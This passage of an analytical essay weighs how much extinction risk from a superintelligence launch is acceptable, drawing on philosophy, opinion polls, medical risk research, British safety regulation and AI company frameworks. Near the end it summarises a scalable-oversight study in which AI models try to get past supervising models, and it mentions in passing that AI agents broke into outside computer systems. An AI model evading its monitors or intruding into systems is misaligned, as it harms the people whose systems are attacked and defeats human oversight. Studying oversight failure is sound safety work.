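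The second reason is sound and exposes a gap in the reader's argument. If the second deal is horrible mainly because some people kill others for their own benefit, the first deal can lead to a worse result without being horrible for the same reason. The first reason is weaker. A company that launches a system it believes has a 32 percent chance of killing everyone is putting eight billion people at risk, not just allowing progress to continue. The chance that nobody will die doesn't excuse the company, just as it wouldn't excuse a man who fires a gun into a crowd with one chamber in three loaded.

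The findings of Schubert and his colleagues also complicate the reader's argument. The reader expects people to see the survival of a few as a large advantage of the second deal. Most participants did prefer a catastrophe with survivors, but they thought most of the harm lay in the deaths, and each person's chance of dying is 97 percent in both deals. People may well reject both deals because so many of those now alive would probably die, not because of the effect on later generations.

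### A selfish interest in the far future

The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Petra Kosonen argue in *Prudential Longtermism* that self-interest, as well as concern for others, can give people a reason to think about the distant future. A person alive today has some chance of an extremely long life, perhaps because medicine stops ageing or a computer can run a copy of her mind. The chance may be small, but if the life is long enough, most of the expected benefit anyone can give her depends on what happens in the far future. A person-affecting view could then support longtermism without counting anyone who doesn't exist yet.

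It doesn't follow that she should wait like a longtermist. If a successful launch brings a million years of life instead of 1,400, the average person's best delay at a 20 percent risk becomes slightly shorter, about 5 months instead of 8. Her possible future is now vast, but she still has to be alive when it starts. A longtermist can hand the future over to someone else if she dies during the wait, and a self-interested person cannot. (Unless she expects later technology to revive her, in which case her patience increases for the reason that applies to cryonics.)

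This changes how much she should care about the world after the launch. If that world carries a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a fatal disaster, she can expect to live at most 1,000 years, however good the medicine is. Halving that chance would double her expected lifespan. Suppose ten more years of preparation would achieve this, perhaps through better institutions or more reliable safeguards. About 22 percent of people die during the wait in Bostrom's model, but the survivors can expect to live twice as long, so waiting is worthwhile even if it doesn't make the launch itself safer. Bostrom's model can't produce this result because it fixes people's remaining life expectancy at 1,400 years after a successful launch, regardless of how long they prepared.

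The argument holds only for someone who is very patient. A person who discounts the future at 3 percent a year gives everything more than 150 years away about 1 percent of the total weight, so a million years are worth hardly more to her than a few centuries. She must also care about whoever carries her memories in the year 100,000. Many people would doubt that this is still them, and for those people, caring about the far future still means caring about others.

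### Taking risks for people who may never exist

Someone who wants to speak for future generations might say that those generations would never agree to a gamble with their existence. Buchak's rule for climate policy, which gives extra weight to a policy's worse outcomes, rests on a related idea. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, examines whether that idea is sound.

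Buchak argues that when you choose for another person, you should use his attitude to risk if you know it. If you don't, you should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, so that he can't fairly complain that you gambled too much. Nobody knows the attitudes of future people, so she concludes that choices which mainly affect them should be very cautious. As a rough limit to reasonable caution, she suggests caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half.

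That is much more caution than Bostrom's main case assumes. One way to extend it to other probabilities is to raise the chance of a good outcome to the power of 2.6, which turns an even chance into one sixth. In the choice between 40 years for certain and a gamble on 1,400, the highest acceptable risk then falls from 97 to about 75 percent. For living people, this kind of respect has a clear meaning and lowers the highest acceptable risk.

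Caution on behalf of future people doesn't necessarily mean a low limit for extinction risk, because the limit depends on whether extinction or a miserable future counts as the worst case. Mogensen reports the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's argument that humanity's survival is itself a gamble, since the future could be wonderful or terrible. In a simplified model with apparently reasonable numbers, a very cautious planner who wants the greatest total well-being should support voluntary human extinction to avoid the terrible outcomes. Pettigrew doesn't recommend this. He treats it as a reason to distrust combining a theory of value with a theory of choice and following the result wherever it leads.

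Mogensen's own objection concerns the order in which a planner does the calculation. He imagines a lottery with 100 tickets and two cautious people, Afryea and Beom-seok. The planner can choose between two ways of paying out:

| Ticket drawn | First plan: Afryea / Beom-seok | Second plan: Afryea / Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 89 | $1 million / nothing | $1 million / nothing |
| 90 to 99 | $5 million / $1 million | $1 million / $5 million |
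| 100 | nothing / $1 million | $1 million / nothing |

Both people prefer the second plan. Afryea likes it because she gets a million dollars for certain. Beom-seok will probably win nothing under either plan, so he prefers a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize. But whichever ticket comes up, the two plans pay out the same amounts and differ at most in who gets which amount. A planner who adds up everyone's well-being in each outcome and then applies caution to the totals will therefore rank the plans equally. To respect Afryea's and Beom-seok's preferences, she has to first work out what each plan is worth to each person, then combine the results.

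A planner can combine what a gamble is worth to each person in a fixed group, but she can't do this for future people, because her choice affects who exists. If a launch goes ahead this year, different people will meet and have children than if it happens in ten years, and if it kills everyone, there will be no children. A woman who would be born in 2150 after a successful launch doesn't exist in the outcome where the launch fails. Mogensen argues that it makes no sense to ask how much a gamble is worth to someone, given her attitude to risk, if she exists in only some of its outcomes, so the planner has no such values to combine.

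The planner could try to rescue the method by assigning zero well-being to people who never exist, so that everyone has a value in every outcome. But many philosophers deny that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. If they are right, the zero has no justification beyond making the calculation possible. The planner would also have to respect the caution of a huge number of possible people, nearly all of whom will never exist whatever she does.

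If Mogensen is right, the woman who wants to wait for a risk near zero can't claim to report the wishes of people in 2150, though she could report her neighbours' wishes. She can argue that future people's lives would be good and that a world with them is better than one without, but this is a moral claim that her neighbours may reject. She can also say that she badly wants humanity to continue, which counts as the preference of one person among the eight billion alive now.

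## What people say about speed and risk

Every limit so far is a calculation of what someone in a given position should want. A few people have also said how much risk they would accept, and pollsters have asked thousands of others how fast AI should develop.

Scott Aaronson gave the best-known personal limit in early 2023, while he was working on safety at OpenAI. He wrote that his Faust parameter, the highest chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, "might be as high as ...", or 2 percent. He would stake his own life, his two children's and everyone else's for knowledge, whereas people gain extra years or money in the bargain that Bostrom and Jones consider.

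Some readers took Aaronson's 2 percent for his estimate of the danger. He corrected them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, then estimated that the race to build AI also had about a 2 percent chance of playing a central part in human extinction. He thought AI was about as likely, perhaps more likely, to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

Aaronson doesn't say what happens if humanity turns the bargain down, and his answer could depend on it. Even before AI, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2 percent, because of nuclear war, climate change and other dangers. If AI reduced those dangers by more than it added, he could accept the 2 percent without learning anything in return. He also admits that his calm is partly emotional, which a calculation based on age and income would miss. As a boy he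 fought bullies and school officials who held clever children back, and fearing a superintelligence for its intelligence feels to him like siding with those bullies and officials.

Häggström is 58, and he writes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has an unusual amount of influence over whether he lives to 65. His opposition to a fast launch fits his own interests. At American death rates, a 58-year-old who cared only about reaching the much longer life AI might bring would wait about 11 years if the risk today were 50 percent. But Häggström argues from concern for future generations rather than his own prospects, and he objects that Bostrom's model has no place for that concern. He expects some people to reply that the public is confused and would want what the model recommends if it thought clearly. He calls this paternalism, and while he can accept some kinds, he can't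 accept one that offers people much longer lives at a 95 percent risk of killing them all.

One of his readers disagreed, and would "absolutely" accept a 1 percent risk of extinction and seriously consider 20 percent if success gave everyone, now and later, a good life of 1,000 years. The reader also sees a very high risk that humanity without superintelligence will die out within 1,000 years or end up in a dictatorship. Anyone who expects that has less to lose from a gamble. The reader still agreed that safety work should come first, so the 20 percent is a limit only for a choice between having superintelligence and never having it.

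The reader also suggested studying what ordinary people would accept and warned Häggström not to assume the result of a referendum.

### Asking for a number

No sound survey seems to have measured what probability of catastrophe the public would accept for stated benefits. The closest is *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a set of questions posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users have thought about extinction for years. The median answer to "At what P(doom) is it unacceptable to develop AGI?" was 1 percent, but only five to seven people answered.

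That question would have been hard to answer even with a much larger sample, because the respondents disagreed about what "doom" means. Of the 21 people who answered a separate question about this, about 80 percent did not count an AI takeover without mass deaths as doom. One person who did count it set their limit for acceptable risk at 80 percent, reasoning that people who had lost control might still get help with poverty and aging. That limit is lower than Bostrom's 97 percent, but it mostly covers outcomes that people survive, and the respondent also recommended pausing at AGI before going on to superintelligence.

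Another commenter refused to name any ordinary percentage, saying that the question amounts to asking how many people you are willing to kill in expectation, and that a million and a billion are both monstrous answers. Someone replied that even a 0.01 percent chance of extinction comes to roughly a million expected deaths, while billions of people will die in the coming decades without AGI. They also asked whether a United Nations vote would make the gamble acceptable. This is the right question, because the commenter had objected partly to anyone taking the gamble unilaterally, and a vote would remove only that part of the objection.

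Surveys more often ask how likely extinction is, which doesn't show how much risk anyone would accept. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,407 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated a median answer of 15 percent and an average of 26 percent for the whole population. The most common answer was about 1 percent.

The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities offered verbal categories instead of percentages, and an estimated 66 percent of Americans thought extinction by AI was "not at all likely". A survey about acceptable risk would probably have the same problem, because people who do not usually think in percentages might answer 10 percent when they mean "a little".

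People who seem to worry little about AI may still have strict limits on the risk they would accept. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause extinction. Only 6 percent of all the voters named AI as one of their top two issues. The title overstates this finding, because a voter who can't pay the rent may put the cost of living first and still find a 1 percent risk of extinction unacceptable. She may also doubt that any politician could do much about the risk.

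### Age and the pace of AI

Polls about the speed of AI can at least test whether the people who would gain most from an early launch want one. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* asked American adults to choose among four options for the country's AI companies. Thirty percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. According to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 14 percent wanted them to keep the current pace and 5 percent wanted them to speed up.

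The timing model roughly predicts the large majority for caution. Suppose Americans put the risk of a launch today at 15 percent, the median 2023 guess for the chance of extinction, and expect safety work to remove 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. At actual death rates, everyone in ordinary health under about 70, or roughly five in six adults, should then want to wait, and the rest should want a launch at once. Far fewer than a sixth of adults ask for more speed. The model also predicts that nearly all of them are old, so support for speed should differ clearly between age groups.

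Pollsters have found differences, but they point in opposite directions. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 64 percent of respondents said AI is developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace is about right and 8 percent said it is too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026) gives the figures by age. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) covers a poll from four months earlier that offered nearly the same choices. In May 2025, Axios Harris pollsters asked 2,123 adults whether companies should "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", as AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports.

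| Poll | Answer | Youngest group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 70% (under 30) | 60% (60 and over) |
| YouGov, May 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 64% (under 30) | 79% (65 and over) |
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | Companies should go slowly | 74% (Generation Z) | 91% (Baby Boomers) |

Only the AP-NORC result follows the order the model predicts, and even there most older people think AI is moving too fast. In the other two polls, older people want more caution than younger people. The Harris figures don't rise steadily with age, because Millennials, at 63 percent, were less cautious than Gen Z.

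Two Fox News polls taken within a few months of each other found opposite age patterns in views on the speed of AI. In December 2025, pollsters asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development, to manage the risks, and rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. According to *Voters say go slow on AI development*, voters under 30 were more likely to want a slower pace, and voters 65 and over were more willing to move ahead quickly. Early in 2026, the pollsters asked instead whether the use of AI was moving too quickly. Older voters were more likely to think so, according to *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. Some older voters may have wanted to stay ahead of China but still felt that AI was spreading through daily life too quickly.

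Part of the disagreement may come from a real change among the young. Gallup (2026) found that 47 percent of adults aged 18 to 29 now believe AI does more harm than good, up from 36 percent a year earlier. Pew Research Center (2026) found that concern among under-30s was still rising in June, while most of the rise among older people came before 2024. But a change among the young can't explain why fewer older people complained about the pace in September than in May. Several companies' AI agents had broken into outside computer systems in the meantime, which would be unlikely to reassure them. Chance and small differences between the surveys probably account for some of the gap, since an age group of 200 people has a margin of error of about 7 points.

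The prediction that old people want AI sooner does not hold for Americans in general. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, concludes that views don't closely follow age. On a question closer to the danger of a launch, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) similarly reports that voters want companies to build the most powerful systems only if people can shut them down and keep them under control, by margins that hold across age groups. The institute campaigns for AI safety, but that gives it no obvious reason to hide a difference between old and young.

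### Income and health

Survey evidence also fails to support the prediction that poorer people would be eager for AI to arrive. In November 2025, Fox News asked 1,005 registered voters whether AI was good or bad for their jobs, daily lives, careers, mental health and society. *How do voters feel about AI?* reports that voters with household incomes of $50,000 or more were more likely to call it good on every question. This is an indirect test, because someone can think AI is bad for her job now and still want a superintelligence that would make her rich. But if poorer Americans were eager for AI to arrive, answers like these should show some sign of it.

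Fears about work are a likely reason for poorer people to want slower AI development. In YouGov's May poll, 56 percent of people with family incomes under $50,000 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs their families rely on, compared with 47 percent of people with higher incomes. Bostrom and Jones count what poor people would gain from a successful launch but do not subtract the wages some would lose before it. A cleaner with no savings could reasonably want a slower pace even if she expected to be better off in 20 years.

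Many people also value wealth less than Jones's planner does. *My hobby running deranged surveys* asked a paid online panel whether it would be good if everyone made ten times as much money, after inflation. Only 39 percent of Americans were in favour, and 19 percent were opposed. Jones's planner with logarithmic utility would run a dangerous AI for decades to make people 55 times richer. The answers may partly reflect suspicion, since one commenter pointed out that people dislike offers that sound too good to be true. Another commenter thought at first that nothing would change if everyone's income rose equally. Still, people who see little point in a tenfold raise for everyone are unlikely to risk extinction to get it.

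All these surveys are American, so they cannot test Bostrom's claim about poor countries. A household earning $40,000 a year in Ohio is rich by Malawi's standards, and its members can expect to live much longer than Malawians.

The claim about sick people is also untested. The published accounts of these polls compare people by age, party and sometimes income, but not by health. An ordinary poll would be too small to test the claim. A little over 1 percent of American adults die each year, so a sample of 1,000 would include about a dozen people in their last year of life, and the sickest of them would probably not respond. Testing whether dying people want superintelligence sooner would require a survey of patients.

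### Why the old are not in a hurry

One possible explanation is that old people do not want much longer lives, but the only relevant figures here suggest that adults in general do. *My hobby running deranged surveys* asked Americans whether they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth if they could change their minds at any time. Sixty-six percent said yes, 14 percent said no, and the rest were unsure. The answers hardly changed when respondents were also told that overpopulation and inequality had been solved.

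People's answers probably depend a great deal on whether they are promised youth along with the extra years. Commenters on the survey pointed to academic studies with very different results, and one commenter noted that a Pew survey about living to 120 had found the least enthusiasm. People who imagine 40 more years of frailty may well decline. People can also want a long life without wanting society to pursue it. Only 35 percent thought technology for a much longer, healthy life should be a top priority for humanity, and as many disagreed. Just 27 percent favoured having themselves preserved after death, even if doctors could revive them a few decades later to live forever.

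The same author asked whether building superintelligent AI would be a good idea. Six percent said it would be a good idea, and 75 percent said it would be a bad one. The questions went to separate samples of a few hundred people each, but if both results hold for the country, at least 41 percent of Americans would like to live forever but still oppose building superintelligence, so something else outweighs their wish for a longer life.

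Many of them may not expect superintelligence to happen. In mid-2025 only 25 percent of the author's respondents thought superhuman AI would ever be possible, and about half a year later the share was 35 percent. An 80-year-old woman who thinks it impossible has no reason to hurry towards it, and when a pollster asks about the pace of AI, she will think of something else. The people the Los Angeles Times quotes alongside the AP-NORC results are clearly thinking of other things. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, pictures self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night, and his own job gone. Stephanie Stewart, a 53-year-old teacher in Utah, is afraid for children and teenagers. Kelly Opp, 62, is not bothered by the speed, but she worries that AI will make people lazy and weaken their personal connections.

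CBS News found in September that most Americans think AI can lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. But expecting a better cancer drug is not the same as expecting 1,400 years of life, and a better drug justifies far less risk.

Stewart's concern for children fits the idea that old people want caution for the sake of the young, but none of these polls asked about grandchildren, so there is no direct evidence for it. In the family of three, equal concern for each other brought the grandfather and grandson to the same date. The same concern between age groups would make them agree, which is close to what CBS found. For old people to be more cautious, as in YouGov's May poll, they would have to care more about the young than the young care about them, which many parents would say is the case.

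General attitudes to risk could have a similar effect. The economists Thomas Dohmen, Armin Falk and their colleagues have found that people tend to become less willing to take risks as they age. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, a modest difference in caution can cancel the difference in stakes. Suppose the grandson, with 60 years left, is barely willing to accept Bostrom's coin flip when heads doubles his remaining years. His grandfather, with 9 years left, accepts it only if heads triples his. Both would then launch at any risk below about 96 percent.

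Caution has less effect on the choice between an early launch and a late one, because a long wait is also dangerous for older people. General caution also can't explain why older people were more worried than the young in May and less worried in September, since people's attitudes to risk don't change that quickly.

Different beliefs about the danger may explain some of the remaining difference between age groups. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people about a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Most people in every age group supported it, but those aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree. If young people were less afraid of extinction than older people, they might have been less cautious even though they had more years to lose.

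The best-supported explanation is doubt about who will benefit. In YouGov's May poll, 45 percent of people under 30 thought it likely that AI would bring economic gains for everyone, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over, and the older group was more likely to call the pace too fast. In Fox's December poll, 54 percent of voters under 30 expected AI to increase income inequality, compared with 33 percent of those aged 65 and over, and the younger group wanted more caution. In both polls, the age group with more doubts about who would gain also wanted to go slower. Two polls can't prove that the doubts cause the caution, but YouGov found the same link between individuals. Among people who thought gains for everyone were unlikely, 69 percent were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, while most of those who thought such gains were likely were optimistic.

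Only 3 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45 percent had none. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 71 percent of adults said those companies are trying to make scientific and medical advances, and 78 percent said they are trying to give themselves more power. An old man who believes both may expect a cure to exist in time for him but doubt that he will get it.

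## Limits set by medicine, safety regulators and AI companies

Health researchers often ask sick people how much danger they would accept from a treatment, a question pollsters have not asked dying people about AI. The researchers call the answer the maximum acceptable risk, meaning the highest chance of a serious harm, sometimes death, that a patient would take for a stated benefit. These studies show how much people's limits differ, and in medicine patients can mostly follow their own. Safety regulators set one limit for everybody, and AI companies have borrowed the regulators' vocabulary.

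### How much danger patients accept

Few people can say offhand whether they would accept a risk of 0.5 percent or 5 percent. Researchers therefore show patients pairs of hypothetical treatments that differ in several ways and ask which they would take. They then use a statistical model to estimate from many such choices how much each feature matters. If relief from severe symptoms adds four points to a treatment's score, for example, and each extra tenth of a percentage point of cancer risk subtracts half a point, the patient would accept up to 0.8 percentage points of added cancer risk for that relief.

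*Crohn's disease patients' risk-benefit preferences* reports a study of this kind among people with a chronic inflammation of the gut. The hypothetical treatments varied in daily symptoms, complications, time between flare-ups, steroid use and the yearly risk of three life-threatening side effects: a brain infection, other serious infections and lymphoma. Patients would accept an average yearly risk of 0.69 to 0.81 percent, depending on the side effect, for a treatment that took them from severe symptoms to remission. They would accept 0.39 to 0.55 percent to go from moderate symptoms to remission.

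These limits apply to a single year, so they are less small than they look beside the ones in debates about AI. Someone who accepts a 0.75 percent risk every year for ten years accepts a total risk of about 7 percent. If the side effect were always fatal, a patient with 40 years left would give up almost four months of life expectancy for each year without symptoms.

*Patient preferences in the benefit–risk assessment of atopic dermatitis treatments in China*, a survey of people with eczema, found that those with more severe disease accepted more risk. A patient interviewed for *Advanced therapy options, choice, access, and treatment empowerment for inflammatory bowel disease* said, "If you're ill you're willing to take more chances and risks". This supports Bostrom's claim that sick people have reason to accept more danger, at least when they face the danger themselves.

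The evidence on age is mixed. Older patients in the eczema survey accepted more risk, but *Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives* found the opposite for one side effect. Its 289 participants, all close relatives of arthritis patients, imagined that they had a 60 percent chance of developing the disease within two years and that a drug could lower it to 20 percent. On average they would accept a 9 percent risk of serious infection to take the drug, but people over 60 would accept less than younger people. This is consistent with the timing model, in which old people accept more risk because success would add centuries to their lives. Preventing arthritis gives an old person fewer good years than it gives a young person, and an infection is probably more dangerous to the old person.

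Averages hide large differences even among people with the same disease. *Beware the Law of Averages* describes a survey of 811 Crohn's patients who fell into three groups. The largest group, 61 percent, cared most about how long their symptoms lasted, while 25 percent cared most about avoiding steroids and 14 percent about the risks of treatment. To avoid a year of moderate symptoms, the first group would accept a risk of serious infection above the survey's maximum of 30 percent. The second group would accept 12 percent and the third 16 percent.

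The group most worried about treatment risks accepted more infection risk than the steroid group, but it was much stricter about surgery. To accept a treatment that raised the risk of needing an operation by 5 percent, it wanted more than 12 months of relief, while the largest group wanted only 1.2 months. A patient can be more willing to accept some risks than others, so her limit for infections is a poor guide to her limit for anything else.

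All three infection limits are also more than twenty times as high as the limit for moderate symptoms in the first Crohn's study. The two surveys may have described the infections differently, and people's answers are probably influenced by the range of risks offered. A survey about superintelligence would have the same problem. One that offered 1,400 years of life and risks of up to 90 percent would probably produce higher limits than one whose options stopped at 1 percent.

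The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used this kind of research to make decisions about real products. Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues surveyed 540 American adults with obesity about weight-loss devices (*Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making*, 2015). They built a tool that calculates the smallest weight loss for which a patient would accept a given risk of death, or the highest risk she would accept for a given weight loss. A risk-tolerant patient would accept a 0.01 percent risk of death to lose about 10 percent of her weight and keep it off for five years. More cautious patients would want to lose more weight for the same risk.

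The agency considered this survey when it approved its first obesity device in almost a decade, Gebben says in *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information over the Total Product Life Cycle*, a training module for device makers. RTI's *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions* adds that nobody can say how much weight the agency gave the survey.

When patients disagree about how much risk to accept, the FDA doesn't have to apply the average limit to everyone. *A Framework for Incorporating Patient Preferences Regarding Benefits and Risks* (Ho, Saha and colleagues, 2016) explains that the agency can limit approval of a device to patients who think its benefits exceed its risks. Doctors can't look up this preference as they would a patient's age or diagnosis, so they have to discuss it with the patient. The FDA will not approve a device that exposes patients to an unreasonable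 risk, even if some patients would accept it. Patients can therefore apply their own limits only when choosing among treatments the FDA has approved.

### Chosen and imposed risks

A patient can refuse a treatment that seems too risky, but people who live downwind of a chemical plant can escape the danger only if they can afford to move. The American engineer Chauncey Starr made the distinction between chosen and imposed risks central to the study of risk in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). People who choose a risk, as skiers do, weigh the danger against the pleasure by their own standards and can stop if they change their minds, but when a government or company imposes a risk, it does the weighing for them.

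Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure to various activities with rough estimates of the monetary value of their benefits. He concluded that, for the same benefit, the public accepts about a thousand times as much risk from activities people choose as from those imposed on them.

The exact ratio is doubtful, because Starr inferred what people accept from what they put up with. A miner may go down the pit because he can find no other job, and his neighbours may not know how dangerous the spoil heap above their village is. In *Revealed Preferences* (1975), a memorandum on Starr's figures, Otway and Cohen mention surveys as another way to find out what a society prefers. Still, the distinction is sound and applies to AI. An engineer who joins an AI company has chosen to take part in the launch, but almost everyone else who could die in it has not.

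### One ceiling for every neighbour

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, puts numbers on this distinction. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE's 2001 account of how it makes decisions, sets the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for the public when a company or government imposes the risk for society's benefit. This tenfold difference is far smaller than Starr's thousandfold one. HSE wrote in June 2025 that it did not intend to change the principles behind the framework.

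HSE rules out any activity whose risk is above the ceiling, whatever its benefits, apart from exceptional cases. It generally regards a risk below one in a million a year as insignificant. Between these two levels, people may tolerate a risk for the sake of jobs, electricity or convenience, but only if whoever creates it keeps it as low as is reasonably practicable. A factory owner whose neighbours face a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, which is below the ceiling, therefore still has to fit a cheap valve that would halve it. People debating AI often leave this duty out and treat any risk below the acceptable level as permission to go ahead.

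The ceiling comes from the idea that every individual has a right to a certain level of protection. HSE contrasts this idea with adding up costs and benefits, which sets no upper limit on the danger to any one person. The ceiling limits everyone's probability of death, but not how much life they could lose. A risk of 1 in 10,000 shortens life expectancy by about two days for the 20-year-old in the family of three and by about eight hours for his 80-year-old grandfather.

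To check whether a plant is safe enough, HSE considers the danger to a "hypothetical person" in a fixed relation to it, often the person most exposed, rather than assessing every neighbour. For radiation from a nuclear plant, this might be a child who never leaves the nearest house. If one such person does not cover everybody, HSE adds others, such as somebody who eats a lot of locally grown food. Unlike the average person in Bostrom's model, these hypothetical people are meant to ensure that nobody's danger is hidden by an average.

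HSE treats accidents that could kill many people at once separately, because a small risk to each neighbour can still add up to a disaster the public would not accept. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived beside large industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE then applied the standard elsewhere.

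A superintelligence launch would fail these tests by a wide margin. If the public limit applied to it and the whole danger fell in a single year, a 10 percent risk would be a thousand times too high. If the risk today were 50 percent and safety work cut the remaining risk by a tenth each year, the launch would have to wait 81 years. The 20-year-old would be 101 by then, but judging by his own prospects, he would choose to launch after 27 years.

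The limit for large accidents would be stricter still. HSE refers to methods for extending it beyond 50 deaths. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises, an accident that kills eight billion people may happen at most once in 800 billion years. HSE warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam.

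These ceilings would therefore be too strict even for a healthy young person, if a successful launch brought very long lives. HSE designed them for people who get cheaper goods or a more reliable power supply from a nearby hazard. Someone who might gain centuries of life has reason to accept more risk than the ceilings allow, but someone who would gain nothing does not.

HSE does not apply its numbers rigidly either. It calls them guidelines and says the limits for individuals "rarely bite" because most industries are much safer. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Public concern often leads to stricter rules than the limits require. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies running such activities, although deaths had been rare. The emphasis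 on public opinion predates the framework. In the 1980s, the head of the inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor recommended that public opinion "should underlie the evaluation of risk", as HSE recalled in its guidance on nuclear power stations.

### "Intolerable" risk in AI policy

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks that state when severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable", the UK government announced. They also agreed that, in the most extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. The companies included OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai.

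The law firm Freshfields notes that each AI company decides what level of risk is intolerable. The companies agreed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments, but only "as appropriate". HSE's limits also leave room for judgment, but a chemical company cannot choose how much risk its neighbours must tolerate.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations at the same summit agreed to develop common risk thresholds. They also agreed to decide together when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without suitable safeguards, for example by helping someone build biological or chemical weapons. Such a threshold identifies a dangerous ability, but it doesn't set an acceptable probability of catastrophe once the safeguards are in place, which a figure for acceptable risk is supposed to do.

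OpenAI and Anthropic have set limits on risk in their own frameworks without giving a probability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain capabilities. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below "acceptable levels".

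Both documents also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor went ahead with a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. This fits Fischhoff's argument about older technologies that what counts as acceptable depends on the alternative. The exception may be rational for a company in a race, since its own caution does little good if a rival is already causing the danger. But the people exposed could then have weaker protection just when several companies are taking risks at once.

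The European Union also uses the word "acceptable". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Under the chapter's fourth commitment, companies set their own criteria for accepting "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers. They then determine whether a model meets those criteria and decide whether to proceed.

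The code's stated aims include promoting the use of trustworthy AI, so its drafters had benefits in mind. But the commitment on acceptable risk does not mention benefits or who would be exposed. A company can follow it without considering whether a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old have the same interest in a launch.

| | Who sets the limit | What it applies to | Role of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
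| Weight-loss devices | The patient, among devices the FDA approves | Her own risk of death or injury | Larger benefits justify larger risks |
| Industrial risks in Britain | HSE, guided by public and political debate | A hypothetical person's yearly risk of death, with a separate limit for large accidents | None above the ceiling, except in exceptional cases |
| Seoul commitments | Each company, with outside advice | Severe risks from a model | None stated |
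| EU code, fourth commitment | Each company | Systemic risks from a model | None stated |

Leaving benefits out stops a company from justifying a dangerous model by promising a cure for cancer. HSE also leaves benefits out when a risk is above its ceiling, but it can do this because somebody other than the factory owner chose that ceiling. A company that chooses its own ceiling can take the hoped-for benefits into account without telling anybody.

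### The Compton constant

In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to at least calculate and publish the chance of losing control of a superintelligence before they build one. He called this number the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb. According to a well-known story, Compton and his colleagues calculated the chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and went ahead because it was small enough.

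*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, explores how such a calculation might work. It examines a plan in which a trusted AI supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. The researchers had AI models play games in which one side supervises and the other tries to get past it. From the results, they estimated that supervision of a much stronger system (400 points higher on a chess-style rating scale) would succeed about 52 percent of the time in a debate, but only 9 percent of the time in a war game.

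The paper suggests that the chance of failure could serve as a Compton constant if researchers repeated the work in more realistic settings, but these figures don't provide one for real superintelligence. It also makes Häggström's point that the danger adds up when people repeat the gamble.

People could lose control of AI without everyone dying. A company that reported a 20 percent Compton constant, the probability of losing control, would therefore not have given the catastrophe probability that Bostrom's model needs.

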